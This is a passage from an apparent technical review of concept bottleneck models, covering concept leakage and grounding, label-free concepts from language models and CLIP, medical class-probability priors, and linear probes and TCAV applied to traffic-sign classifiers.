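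The model's 43 per cent is close to the 37.5 per cent from the workers' answers, but the model learned from species-wide labels, while the workers' figure comes from per-image ones. The same design trained on per-image labels reached only 25 per cent, so the close match may be partly luck.

The last row of the table is the ablation's clearest evidence of leakage. Adding the species to the training goal raised the accuracy of identifying species from the scores by 12 points but lowered concept accuracy by 20 points.

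Sharing features lowered the amount of class information, although the list of routes would suggest an increase. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to the cosine. One list of features can point in only one direction, so it can't closely match both the colour and the pattern of the same wing at once.

### Where the concept scores come from

Even a model restricted to small patches could choose the wrong patch. Saralajew and colleagues could check this because every score comes from one known patch, whose position they compared with the recorded position of the body part. They counted a hit when the two were within about 34 pixels. They included only cases in which the part was visible and the model correctly predicted the concept, so hidden parts can't explain the misses. The table shows the share of hits.

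| Part named by the concept | Species-wide training labels | Per-image training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With species-wide labels, the model usually relies on the head, even for concepts that describe the body, wing or tail. The head is highly distinctive of the species, and the species determines every concept label, so a patch of the head is a good proxy for all of them. Per-image labels weaken this shortcut because the label for a tail concept then depends partly on the photograph. The overall improvement is modest, from 42 to 48 per cent of cases, and the model still almost never locates tails and legs.

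Saralajew and colleagues then blurred the part each concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the patch model trained on species-wide labels, scores fell by 0.44 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring an unrelated part lowered them by about 0.28, nearly two-thirds as much. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.76, but blurring other parts lowered the scores for their own concepts by only 0.14. This is consistent with the model using the head as a proxy.

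Blurring the named part lowered the concept embedding model's concept scores by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring an unrelated part had almost the same effect. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases. The change in concept scores would explain almost nothing about these new predictions.

Raman and colleagues had already reported similar numbers for CUB, using black masks instead of blurring. They measured the average change in a concept's score after covering the part it names and after covering an unrelated part. The changes were 0.113 and 0.107 respectively for an ordinary bottleneck, and 0.035 and 0.034 for a concept embedding model. In one example, covering a bird's tail left the predicted tail colour unchanged. They suggest that the model predicts the tail's colour from the body or head, perhaps because some training photographs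 hide the tail and its colour can only be predicted from other parts.

Raman and colleagues recommend embedding models, partly because changes outside an object's region affected their scores less in images of simple shapes. Saralajew and colleagues instead take the small changes on CUB as a sign that the scores are insensitive to the evidence. This reading fits the bird results better. A grounded score should change a lot when its own part disappears and very little when another part does, but the embedding model's scores change very little in both cases. On photographs of everyday objects, the ordinary bottleneck showed a clearer difference (0.144 against 0.095) than the embedding model did.

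The earliest evidence came from saliency maps. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and that the maps for "leg color" missed the leg with every method they tried. They suspected that saliency methods might be unsuited to bottleneck models, but the blurring and masking tests don't depend on such maps and also support their findings.

Koh and colleagues tested a different proxy, the background. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. Each species had its own kind of scene during training, and they shuffled these pairings for the test. An ordinary classifier misclassified 63 per cent of the test images, and a jointly trained bottleneck 48 per cent. They attribute the bottleneck's advantage to concepts that several species share, because such a concept appears against several kinds of background. But the bottleneck's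 error on the original photographs was only 20 per cent, so its concept scores must have relied on the background too. The head is harder to test this way, since it can't be pasted onto another species without changing the bird.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the list of concepts is incomplete, as he thinks most are. If the list omits "scales", a model that bases its answer only on the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. It has to be less accurate or get the missing information some other way.

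One test on CUB used only 22 concepts. A bottleneck with little leakage, whose class predictor had learned from the true labels, identified the species correctly 47.6 per cent of the time. Another model, with 500 additional unnamed units that could carry any useful information, was correct 73.3 per cent of the time. Both predicted the 22 concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

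Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the representation retains the information about the class that the concepts lack, and keeps the information about each concept in the part that changes when someone corrects that concept. To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for predicting the wrong class when all the concepts have their true values. With this penalty, the leaky model also responded well to corrections. For each species, about 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted units matched those of the bottleneck with little leakage, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

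This is a good argument against treating every gain in accuracy as a fault, and Saralajew and colleagues accept it. But it applies only to extra information carried alongside the concept scores, not to a "tail colour" score that the model computes from the head. That score would be misleading even if the class predictor used no extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga uses concept accuracy and the response to corrections as evidence, but neither can detect this problem.

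### What correcting concepts by hand can test

Researchers usually simulate a person's corrections by inserting the correct concept labels, a few at a time, and recording how class accuracy changes. Espinosa Zarlenga treats this change as a test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly.

Giving the model correct concepts does test the class predictor. If accuracy fails to improve, the predictor either doesn't use the concepts or has learned to use their scores in some other way. Koh and colleagues found, for example, that one of their knee X-ray models, which gave little weight to the concepts during training, became slightly worse after corrections.

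The test is much less informative about the concept predictor, because each correction overwrites its output. Once corrections have replaced every score in an ordinary bottleneck, the species prediction no longer depends on the image. A concept predictor that infers the tail's attributes from the head would do just as well as one that looks at the tail.

On CUB, the corrections also supply information about the species. Koh and colleagues replaced groups of related scores, such as all the wing colours, with the species-wide labels. They set concepts that weren't visible in the photograph to 0 to avoid appearing to correct hidden parts. Each corrected group still rules out some of the 200 species, so accuracy would rise even if the original scores came from a lookup.

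A real user would sometimes give different answers from the simulation. For the young bird in the earlier example, she would enter "brown wings", while the simulation would enter the species-wide label, 0. Her correction would be right about the bird, but it might lead the class predictor to choose another species. Koh and colleagues call their CUB results optimistic because they assume that people make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same concepts. The X-rays are a fairer test because radiologists labelled each one separately. There, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

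Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments show that a successful correction may reveal little about the original scores. He penalised a network for predicting the wrong species but not for predicting concepts wrongly, and during training he overwrote some of its units with the true concept labels. The network learned to respond to corrections, and those units came to predict the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections, so their claim that ungrounded scores make corrections unreliable still rests on an argument about how the class predictor learns. Testing it would require per-image corrections on models whose grounding is already known.

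## Birds and medical images: concept labels written by language models

The crowd workers who labelled CUB made about 3.7 million yes-or-no judgements, 312 for each photograph. Few other image collections have comparable concept labels. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) replaced the workers with two pretrained models. A language model writes the list of concepts, and CLIP scores every image against each concept. "Label-free" refers only to the concept labels, since the method still needs a class label for each training image.

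### From a class name to a classifier

Consider the cardinal, one of the 200 species in CUB. This example uses invented phrases and scores, but its steps follow the published method.

The method starts with the class name. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) reuse the procedure in *Show and Tell* and give its three prompts. For the class "cardinal", they ask GPT for the most important features for recognising one, the things people most often see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. The answers might include "a red crest", "a black face mask", "a bird feeder", "a songbird" and "a red cardinal".

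A filter then removes phrases that are too long, too similar to a class name or to another phrase, or a poor match for every training image. It would remove "a red cardinal", for example, because the phrase names the class. The remaining phrases for all 200 species form a single list, which had 370 entries in Benou and Riklin Raviv's experiments. The cut-offs vary between papers. For a set of chest X-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) drops phrases that are longer than 50 characters, have a cosine similarity above 0.9 to a class name or another phrase, or score below 0.2 against even their best-matching training image.

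Next, CLIP scores how well each training photograph matches each phrase. Photographs of crows and cardinals all get a score for "a red crest", and a cardinal with its head behind a branch can score lower than one in full view.

The concept layer learns to reproduce these scores from the features of a backbone. If f(x) is the backbone's list of features for image x, the layer computes W_c f(x), where W_c is a table of weights with one row per phrase. Let q be the layer's scores for one phrase on all the training images, and p CLIP's scores for the same phrase and images. Training adjusts W_c to maximise

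sim(q, p) = (q̄³ · p̄³) / (‖q̄³‖ ‖p̄³‖)

Here q̄ and p̄ are q and p with their own averages subtracted, and the cube applies to each number separately. Suppose CLIP's scores for "a red crest" on four photographs are 0.30, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.19. The average is 0.23, so the differences are 0.07, −0.01, −0.02 and −0.04. Ignoring sign, 0.07 is less than twice as large as −0.04, but its cube is more than five times as large. The layer therefore learns mostly from the photographs that match a phrase unusually well.

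The last step fits a classifier that scores each species with a weighted sum of concept scores. A penalty in the training loss pushes most of the weights to zero, so the score for "cardinal" might depend only on the crest, the mask and a few other concepts.

These methods use class names to write and filter the phrases, and class labels to fit the final classifier. For CUB, researchers usually also start with a backbone already trained to recognise the 200 species, so class labels have shaped that too. Computing the CLIP scores requires no class labels, but CLIP may still recognise a cardinal and give "a black face mask" a high score when the bird faces away from the camera. In that case CLIP has inferred the mask from the species, and the concept layer learns to do the same.

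### Concept maps, hierarchies and image grids

Benou and Riklin Raviv's own method, SALF-CBM, adds locations to the scores. It gives CLIP 49 copies of each training image, each with a red circle drawn around a different point of a 7 by 7 grid. The circle makes CLIP's score depend more on that area, though the rest of the picture still affects it. The 49 scores for a phrase form a concept map, and the concept layer learns to reproduce the whole map. The classifier uses one pooled score per map.

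The table compares accuracies in per cent on CUB, Places365 (scene photographs) and ImageNet. "Sparse" means most weights in the last layer are zero.

| Model | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.70 | 48.56 | 76.13 |
| Ordinary network, sparse | 75.96 | 38.46 | 74.35 |
| Label-free bottleneck, sparse | 74.31 | 43.68 | 71.95 |
| SALF-CBM, sparse | 74.35 | 46.73 | 75.32 |
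| SALF-CBM, not sparse | 76.21 | 49.38 | 76.26 |

The maps do not reduce accuracy, but the evidence that they locate concepts is indirect. Benou and Riklin Raviv compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines and found that the maps placed 76.9 per cent of pixels on the correct side of the outline, against 73.0 per cent for the best of six older methods. For this test they replaced the concepts with phrases of the form "An image of a {class}", so the result shows that the maps can find a whole goose or cheeseburger, but not that the map for "a red crest" peaks on the crest.

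In a test of SALF-CBM, 25 people also rated how well a concept's name described the five images that scored highest for it. SALF-CBM's concepts got better ratings than the neurons of an ordinary network. But if all five images show cardinals, a rater can't tell whether the score depends on the crest or the species.

A phrase written by a language model can relate only loosely to a picture. In one example from Benou and Riklin Raviv, the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter, and they corrected the mistake by raising two concept scores in the area of the lights. One of the concepts was "the ability to change color", which a still photograph can't show.

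*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses two lists of concepts. GPT-4 groups the classes under broader names, such as border collie under dog, then lists features for both levels. General features such as having four legs help predict "dog", and specific ones such as black and white fur help predict the breed. Vemuri and colleagues also arranged concepts from general to specific, but they needed a class-concept table.

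Xie and colleagues add one penalty for contradictory predictions, such as "cat" together with "golden retriever", and another that makes the two concept layers rely on similar areas of the image. They report higher accuracy than earlier sparse bottlenecks and better ratings from human evaluators. However, the second penalty compares each layer's concepts as a group rather than one by one, so it can make both layers rely on the dog without making "black and white fur" depend on the fur.

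Another way to improve the list is to derive it from a trained classifier instead of guessing it from class names. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extract recurring patterns from a classifier and have GPT-4.1 name each one from ten images that activate the pattern and ten that don't. Because they treat each name as a hypothesis, they also have GPT-4.1 label whether the concept is present in up to 1,000 images per concept. A new concept layer learns from these labels instead of from the original pattern.

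To save money, De Santis and colleagues have GPT-4.1 label a 5 by 5 grid of images at once, next to a second grid of examples that strongly activate the pattern. About half of the images to be labelled also activate the pattern. The researchers choose some of the others because they resemble the active ones, and spread both groups across the classes so that a concept doesn't become tied to a few classes. Labelling costs about 14 US cents per concept. The method used 278 concepts for CUB, 73 for the skin lesions of ISIC2018 and 2,648 for ImageNet.

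They compare models whose explanations are equally short. In the table, five concepts account on average for at least 95 per cent of the total contributions to a class score. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |

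The label-free bottleneck's accuracy on CUB is 16 points lower here than in the previous table. Much of its published accuracy evidently depends on many small contributions that someone reading only the top few concepts would miss.

### Medical concepts as probabilities

Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis*, argue that CLIP and similar models perform poorly on subtle medical features. Their Prior-guided Concept Predictor again uses a table with one row per class, but its entries are probabilities. The entry P(cₘ | y) is the probability that an image of disease y shows concept cₘ. For example, the entry for "atypical pigment network" in melanoma, a skin cancer, is 0.97. The probabilities can come from an expert, statistics or a language model.

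Suppose a concept occurs in 70 per cent of melanomas, and a training batch contains ten melanomas. A yes-or-no table would label all ten images 1. If three of the lesions don't show the concept, a predictor that correctly marks them "absent" is penalised three times. A table of probabilities specifies how many of the images should show the concept but not which ones, so the ten predictions only have to average 0.7. The correct predictor then gets no penalty, but neither does one that marks the wrong three lesions "absent" or one that outputs 0.7 for every image.

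The full training loss has four terms:

L = L_trip + L_match + λ_KL · L_KL + λ_ent · L_ent

- L_trip, the triplet loss, pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those from different classes apart.
- L_match penalises wrong diagnoses. The score for class k is Σₘ ĉₘ · P(cₘ | k), the sum of the predicted concepts ĉₘ weighted by that class's row of the table.
- L_KL compares the table with the average prediction for each class in the batch. For one class y it is Σₘ P(cₘ | y) · log(P(cₘ | y) / P̄(cₘ | y)), where P̄ is the average prediction. The sum covers groups of mutually exclusive concepts, such as a big or a small cell.
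- L_ent makes the network concentrate on a few concepts at a time.

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues set λ_KL to 0.3 and λ_ent to 0.01 or 0.03. During training, the network also receives a list of zeros and ones for each image, which determines the concepts it amplifies. The list is drawn at random from the probabilities for the image's class, so it depends only on the disease and chance. After training, when the diagnosis is unknown, the network runs without the list.

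None of these terms prevents the network from recognising the disease and outputting its row of the table. Doing so reduces L_KL to zero, and the network's features can satisfy the triplet loss as well. Any correct variation in concepts between images of the same disease has to come from something other than these terms, for instance from a melanoma that resembles a harmless mole and gets some of the mole's concepts.

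Two of the four datasets have human concept labels to test against. WBCatt contains 10,198 images of five types of white blood cell, labelled with 29 concepts, and PH2 contains 200 images of skin lesions, labelled with eight concepts. The table shows concept accuracy and F1, both in per cent. F1 is high only if the predictor finds most of the concepts that are present and rarely reports absent ones.

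| Concept predictor | WBCatt accuracy | WBCatt F1 | PH2 accuracy | PH2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on per-image labels | 95.29 | 88.77 | 84.38 | 75.38 |
| Trained on class probabilities | 90.24 | 79.00 | 74.46 | 69.02 |
| Same, without L_KL and L_ent | 84.57 | 66.68 | 71.31 | 52.71 |
| CLIP | 41.25 | 41.41 | 56.56 | 32.96 |
| BioMedCLIP | 55.52 | 12.21 | 61.56 | 43.81 |

Training on probabilities clearly beats CLIP and BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. However, the table doesn't test a language model's estimates, which Nahiduzzaman and colleagues used for the other two datasets, HAM10000 (skin lesions) and CXR4 (chest X-rays). Those datasets have no concept labels. The paper doesn't state where the probabilities for WBCatt and PH2 came from. If they were calculated from the datasets' own concept labels, the method had better information than it would have in a new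 field.

The comparison also lacks a baseline that predicts the type of blood cell and outputs the most common value of each concept for that type. An ordinary network could provide this baseline, since it identifies the type with an F1 of 98.9 per cent. Only a score above the baseline would be good evidence that the predictor distinguishes between cells of the same type.

A model can predict concepts well on average and still diagnose poorly. On PH2, a bottleneck trained on the probabilities had a diagnostic F1 of only 45.2 per cent, compared with 77.1 per cent for one trained on per-image labels. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues attribute this to poor predictions of the concepts that matter most for melanoma, such as the atypical pigment network. A different classifier, which uses only the most informative concepts for each image, reached 87.5 per cent with the same kind of training.

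### Comparing model-written labels with human ones

CUB's per-image labels allow a direct test of CLIP. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, used the dataset's own 312 attributes as phrases instead of phrases written by a language model. Measured against the workers' labels, CLIP's scores had an AUC of 0.54 or 0.57, depending on the version of CLIP, where guessing gives 0.5. A simple predictor trained on the workers' labels, using CLIP's image features, reached 0.88 and 0.86. The features therefore contain a good deal of information about the attributes that is missed when CLIP compares images with the phrases. CLIP did better on SUN, a collection of scenes with 102 broader attributes, with an AUC of about 0.74.

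The poor scores hardly affected species classification. In one comparison, a bottleneck built on CLIP's scores identified 83.2 per cent of the birds, and one built on the trained predictor identified 80.0 per cent. But workers marked as present only 15 per cent of the concepts that the CLIP version selected for a bird, compared with 34 per cent for the other version. Panousis and Marcos show two birds with 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so choosing attributes at random for those birds would be right 9 or 10 per cent of the time.

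People seem to notice such mistakes. Fifty participants saw only a model's selected concepts and judged whether its answer was right. Their trust rose with the share of correct concepts (a correlation of 0.94) but not with the model's accuracy.

De Santis and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 293 of the CUB attributes, with 25 images for each:

| How GPT-4.1 saw the images | Agreement with the workers (%) |
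|---|---|
| Grid of 25, attribute name only | 65.91 |
| Grid of 25, with example images | 69.46 |
| One at a time, with example images | 74.00 |

Giving examples and showing one image at a time both help, but showing single images would raise the cost for ImageNet from 370 to 9,250 dollars. The workers' own mistakes limit the agreement any labeller could reach, as De Santis and colleagues point out. Agreement also depends on the share of images that have the attribute. If the 25 images were a random sample of CUB, a labeller that always answered "absent" would agree with the workers about 90 per cent of the time. The three figures are therefore more useful for comparing the procedures than for judging how good the labels are.

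After training on GPT-4.1's concept labels, the concept layer predicted GPT-4.1's labels for test images with an AUC of 0.90 on CUB, 0.81 on ISIC2018 and 0.89 on ImageNet. De Santis and colleagues describe this as evidence that the concepts are consistent and learnable. These scores can't establish that the labels are correct, because GPT-4.1 produced both the training and the test labels.

### Deleting the part a concept names

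In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether label-free scores depend on the right part of the image. They used images of birds, other animals, cars and skin diseases. GPT-4o determined which concepts were present in an image, and the researchers drew a box around the part each concept refers to, such as the wing for "striped blue wing". They then set the pixels in the box to zero and compared the concept's score before and after.

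Saralajew and colleagues report that the label-free models kept 87 to 90 per cent of their concept scores in this test. If a model's score for a striped blue wing stays nearly as high when the wing is gone, the score presumably depended on something else.

The percentage alone is hard to interpret, though, because Jeon and colleagues first convert each raw score to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, which turns 0 into 0.5. If a raw score falls from 0.3 to 0, the converted score falls only from 0.574 to 0.5 and so keeps 87 per cent of its value. If a raw score falls from 4 to 2, the converted score keeps 90 per cent.

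Comparing different parts of the same image avoids this problem. Raman and colleagues masked relevant and irrelevant regions in CUB photographs and found that both had almost the same effect on a label-free model. The scale of the scores can't explain this result, so the two experiments together are good evidence that label-free concept scores on birds are poorly grounded.

Jeon and colleagues address this by cutting each image into small crops and having CLIP compare every crop with every phrase. Their model learns a prototype, or typical set of features, for each concept, and CLIP's scores for the crops guide which prototypes each area should resemble. An extra training term pushes each concept's score to depend on the areas that resemble that concept's prototype. They report better localisation than earlier label-free models at similar class accuracy. On three of the four datasets, GPT-4o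 also judged more of the model's most influential concepts to be present, although GPT-4o had written the concepts itself.

### Random words as concepts

A concept bottleneck can classify most images correctly even when its concepts are nonsense. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" in one version and vocabulary from an article on Roman law in another. This should make a bottleneck much less accurate if it classifies images by means of its concepts. On ImageNet100, which has 100 of the ImageNet classes, a label-free design with a linear concept layer still got more than 85 per cent of the images right, compared with 91.3 per cent for a classifier that used the backbone's features directly, without concepts.

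Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. The concept layer multiplies the features by W_c, and the classifier multiplies the result by another table of weights, W_F. The class scores are therefore W_F W_c f(x), which equals W f(x) for the single table W = W_F W_c.

An example backbone with only two features, a and b, shows why the names don't matter. The score for "yeoxs" is a + b, and the score for "jurisprudentes" is a − b. If 3a + b is a good score for the class "goose", the classifier can compute it as twice the "yeoxs" score plus the "jurisprudentes" score. The two concept scores contain all the information in the two features, so the classifier can undo the concept layer's transformation.

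This works fully only when there are enough concepts. Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 features of their backbone, though De Santis and colleagues cite findings that about half as many concepts as features can be enough. Tapli and colleagues call the concept layer mathematically redundant, but this is too strong for a model that uses only a handful of concepts per class, because a sparse classifier has less freedom to recombine the scores.

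De Santis and colleagues' controls support this. They replaced the concepts for CUB with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and had GPT-4.1 label images for them as before. The real concepts gave higher accuracy than the random phrases when three to five concepts contributed, but not when ten or more did. Even with three to five, the random phrases did much better than chance, and De Santis and colleagues conclude that limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage without eliminating it.

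De Santis and colleagues also found a more basic fault in VLG-CBM, which Srivastava, Yan and Weng introduced in 2024. VLG-CBM gets its concept labels from an object detector that searches images for each phrase. To save time, the detector searches only images of the classes for which the language model suggested the phrase. If the language model suggested "a red crest" only for the cardinal, no other species can get a positive label, even if it has a red crest. Learning the concept is then nearly the same as learning the class. With random phrases, this model came close to an ordinary network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction. When they had the detector check every phrase on every image, accuracy fell for both real and random phrases.

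A model that inspects each photograph can therefore still produce something close to derived labels if the photograph's class determines which questions the model is asked. The original label-free method avoids this particular fault because CLIP scores every phrase on every image.

### Making the concept list matter

Tapli and colleagues' main remedy is to put a non-linear function between two linear layers in the concept predictor. This function sets negative numbers to zero, so W_F and the concept layer no longer merge into a single table. The choice of concepts then affects accuracy. On ImageNet100, using random words lowers accuracy by about 25 points, but it is still around 60 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. CLIP-like scores for a meaningless string still vary with the content of the image, and a classifier can learn from that variation.

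They also propose checking a list of concepts before training. A vision-language model scores every phrase for each image, and they convert the 100 highest scores into probabilities p₁ to p₁₀₀ that add up to 1. The measure is the entropy of these probabilities, −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, averaged over the images. It is low when a few phrases stand out and reaches its maximum of about 4.61 when all 100 fit equally well.

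| Concept list | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 |

The relevant list scores better each time, but on CUB, where it consists of the human-annotated attributes, it scores only slightly better than the Roman law list. This fits Panousis and Marcos's finding that CLIP can barely recognise these attributes, although Tapli and colleagues used a different vision-language model. The measure can quickly rule out a very poor list, but it can't confirm a good one, because a model that confidently picks the wrong phrases also produces a low entropy.

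The non-linear layer lowers class accuracy, so Tapli and colleagues also train the final classifier to imitate one that uses the backbone's features directly. This raises accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3 to 85.5 per cent and on Places365 from 33.6 to 35.4. They acknowledge that the gain might come from leakage and needs further study. Leakage seems a real risk, since the classifier learns to match a teacher that uses no concepts, and may do so by exploiting any class information in the concept scores.

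### Subjects no one will annotate

The best argument for these methods is that without them there would often be no concept labels at all. Labelling the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet for 2,648 concepts would take more than three billion judgements, whereas De Santis and colleagues got a usable sample for 370 dollars. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues note that medical experts have little time and often disagree about subtle features, but a single consultation may be enough to fill in a table of class probabilities. People can also change a machine-written list in minutes, which makes it practical to try many concepts and discard most.

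The argument is persuasive for exploring a dataset, where a wrong label does little harm, but weaker for diagnosis. De Santis and colleagues found that language models often proposed concepts for skin lesions that a photograph can't show, such as "warm to the touch", or that had nothing to do with the images, such as "medical report". In a field without human labels, someone has to notice these errors because they won't show up in any accuracy figure.

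Testing takes far fewer labels than training, however. PH2's 1,600 concept labels, eight for each of its 200 images, were enough to show that CLIP gets about 57 per cent of them right. A hospital that can't annotate its whole archive could still have a specialist label a few hundred images, ideally including images from patients with the same diagnosis but different visible signs.

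## Testing a trained traffic-sign classifier for colour, shape and symbol

Many classifiers already in use were trained only on class labels and have no concept scores to check. Researchers can examine the intermediate values such a network computes, without changing the network. In a traffic-sign classifier, they can test whether these values contain the information that a sign is red or octagonal. If so, they then need to test whether the decision "stop" depends on that information.

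### Fitting a probe to one layer

To test for "octagonal", a researcher collects some images of octagonal signs and some of other signs, runs them all through the network and records the output of one layer. Each image then becomes a list of numbers, the features a. A linear probe calculates the score

v · a + b

by multiplying each feature by its weight in v, adding up the results and adding a constant b. Training adjusts v and b until the score is positive for as many octagonal signs as possible and negative for the others. The points where the score is exactly zero form a plane between the two groups. The list of weights v is perpendicular to this plane and points towards the octagonal side.

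Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call v a concept activation vector. In some cases they needed only 30 images of a concept, which they found with a search engine. According to Lee and colleagues, nearly all methods that test a trained network for a concept chosen in advance are still based on linear models of this kind.

The probe then has to succeed on images it wasn't fitted to. Kim and colleagues found that probes for colours were accurate in every layer, while probes for objects and people became more accurate in later layers. Colour is already in the pixels, so a successful probe for "red" doesn't show that training taught the network anything about red. Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the network would provide a baseline.

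### Signs that do not exist

For their traffic-sign probes, Dankworth and colleagues generated 7,227 small images, each with one shape, one colour scheme, one symbol and a random background. The shapes are a triangle, an inverted triangle, a circle, an octagon and a diamond. The colour schemes are red, blue, yellow with a white border, white with a red border, and white with black symbols. Each shape and each colour scheme appears equally often. Many of the generated signs, such as a yellow triangle with a speed limit of 100, don't exist on real roads.

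The generated signs can show whether an "octagonal" probe responds to the outline or to the lettering, which always occur together in photographs of real signs. A blue diamond marked "STOP", for example, has the lettering without the octagon or the red.

Suppose 4 per cent of the generated signs are marked "STOP", spread evenly over the five shapes. If the "octagonal" probe detected the lettering instead of the shape, only a fifth of the signs it picked out would be octagonal, and it would find only 4 per cent of the octagons, so its F1 would be below 7 per cent. The actual F1 for "octagonal" was at least 98.8 per cent in every network, so the features must contain information about the outline that doesn't come from the lettering, which a high score on photographs couldn't have shown.

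Dankworth and colleagues tested four convolutional networks (LeNet-5, M3, ResNet-8 and VGG-16) and a vision transformer. They considered up to three layers in each network but report only one set of scores per network. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for the sign classes on the benchmark's photographs and for the concepts on the generated signs.

| Network | Sign classes | Colours | Shapes | Symbols | STOP | 50 |
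|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 59.6 | 34.1 |
| M3 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 65.3 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-8 | 83.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 28.7 |
| VGG-16 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.3 | 90.4 | 54.3 |
| Vision transformer | 91.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 22.3 | 19.6 | 15.0 |

The vision transformer almost certainly uses the digits to tell 30 and 50 limit signs apart, since these signs have the same colours and shape and the network recognises the classes so well. The last row therefore does not show that it ignores digits.

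The probes for symbols may have failed because they had too few examples. Some symbols may appear only 15 times in the whole set, which leaves nine images for training. The information may also be in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Or the network may recognise "50" only in its usual place, on a white disc with a red border, and so have learned something closer to the whole sign than to the digits. Comparing the probes' accuracy on realistic and impossible combinations would help distinguish these explanations.

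*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) recommends explaining a class using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class itself. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network recognises the bed first and uses it to identify the room, which is doubtful if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms. Many existing explanations do not follow this recommendation. On a measure that corrects for how common each concept or species is, linear models trained to predict the concepts in the bird dataset CUB had a median score of 2.3 per cent, while the classifier being explained had a median of 65.9 per cent for the species. But a digit on a traffic sign can be hard for a probe to identify and still be the only visible difference between two classes, so the classifier may rely on a concept that the recommendation would exclude.

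### A classifier that relies on coloured rectangles

Dankworth and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with a deliberate shortcut, which they call a semantic bias. They pasted a rectangle of 5 by 5 pixels on the left side of each image, in a different colour for each class. A network could then name the class from the rectangle and ignore the sign. They fitted the same kinds of probe to these networks, with the following F1 scores in per cent:

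| Network trained with rectangles | Sign classes | Colours | Shapes | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 52.2 | 99.7 | 98.6 | 17.0 |
| M3 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 42.1 |
| ResNet-8 | 29.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 45.9 |
| VGG-16 | 68.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.7 |
| Vision transformer | 13.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 44.4 |

The class scores were measured on the original data. The vision transformer scored 13.2 per cent, which suggests that it had learned to rely on the rectangles and could barely classify signs without them. M3 seems to have learned the signs despite the rectangles. Yet the probes identified colours and shapes almost perfectly in all five networks, including those whose decisions evidently depended little on either. The symbol probes even did better on VGG-16 and the vision transformer than they had without the rectangles, although a network that classifies by rectangles needs symbols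 less.

Dankworth and colleagues also measured how often each network's class prediction and its probes agreed with their rules for signs. The vision transformer trained with rectangles complied with the rules 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for the ordinary one. The rule that a red octagon marked "STOP" is a stop sign holds automatically whenever the probe for "STOP" detects nothing, so the researchers don't treat compliance as evidence that a network uses the concepts.

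Dankworth and colleagues removed most of the bias by retraining the networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Standard adversarial images raised the vision transformer's class F1 from 13.2 to 92.6 per cent, and images aimed at breaking the concept rules raised it to 93.9. The second kind also worked slightly better on ResNet-8 and VGG-16, but not on the two smallest networks. Since the standard images already removed most of the bias, the experiment gives only modest support for using concepts in the repair. They leave open whether the advantage would hold for more realistic biases.

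The probes stayed fixed while the networks were retrained. In VGG-16, the F1 of the "STOP" probe fell from 97.7 to 2.1 per cent with the concept-based images, while the class F1 rose from 68.9 to 99.3. The network may still have detected the lettering, but the probe's old weights no longer matched the network's new features. Engineers who update a classifier therefore need to refit its probes before drawing conclusions from them.

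### Measuring the effect on the class score

Kim and colleagues designed a test of whether the class prediction responds to a concept, called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. It takes a very small step from an image's features in the direction v and calculates whether the class score rises. Let h(a) be the network's score for "stop" when the layer's features are a. After a step of size ε, the score is approximately

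h(a + εv) ≈ h(a) + ε ∇h(a) · v

where the gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the class score rises with each feature. The effect per unit of step is the directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

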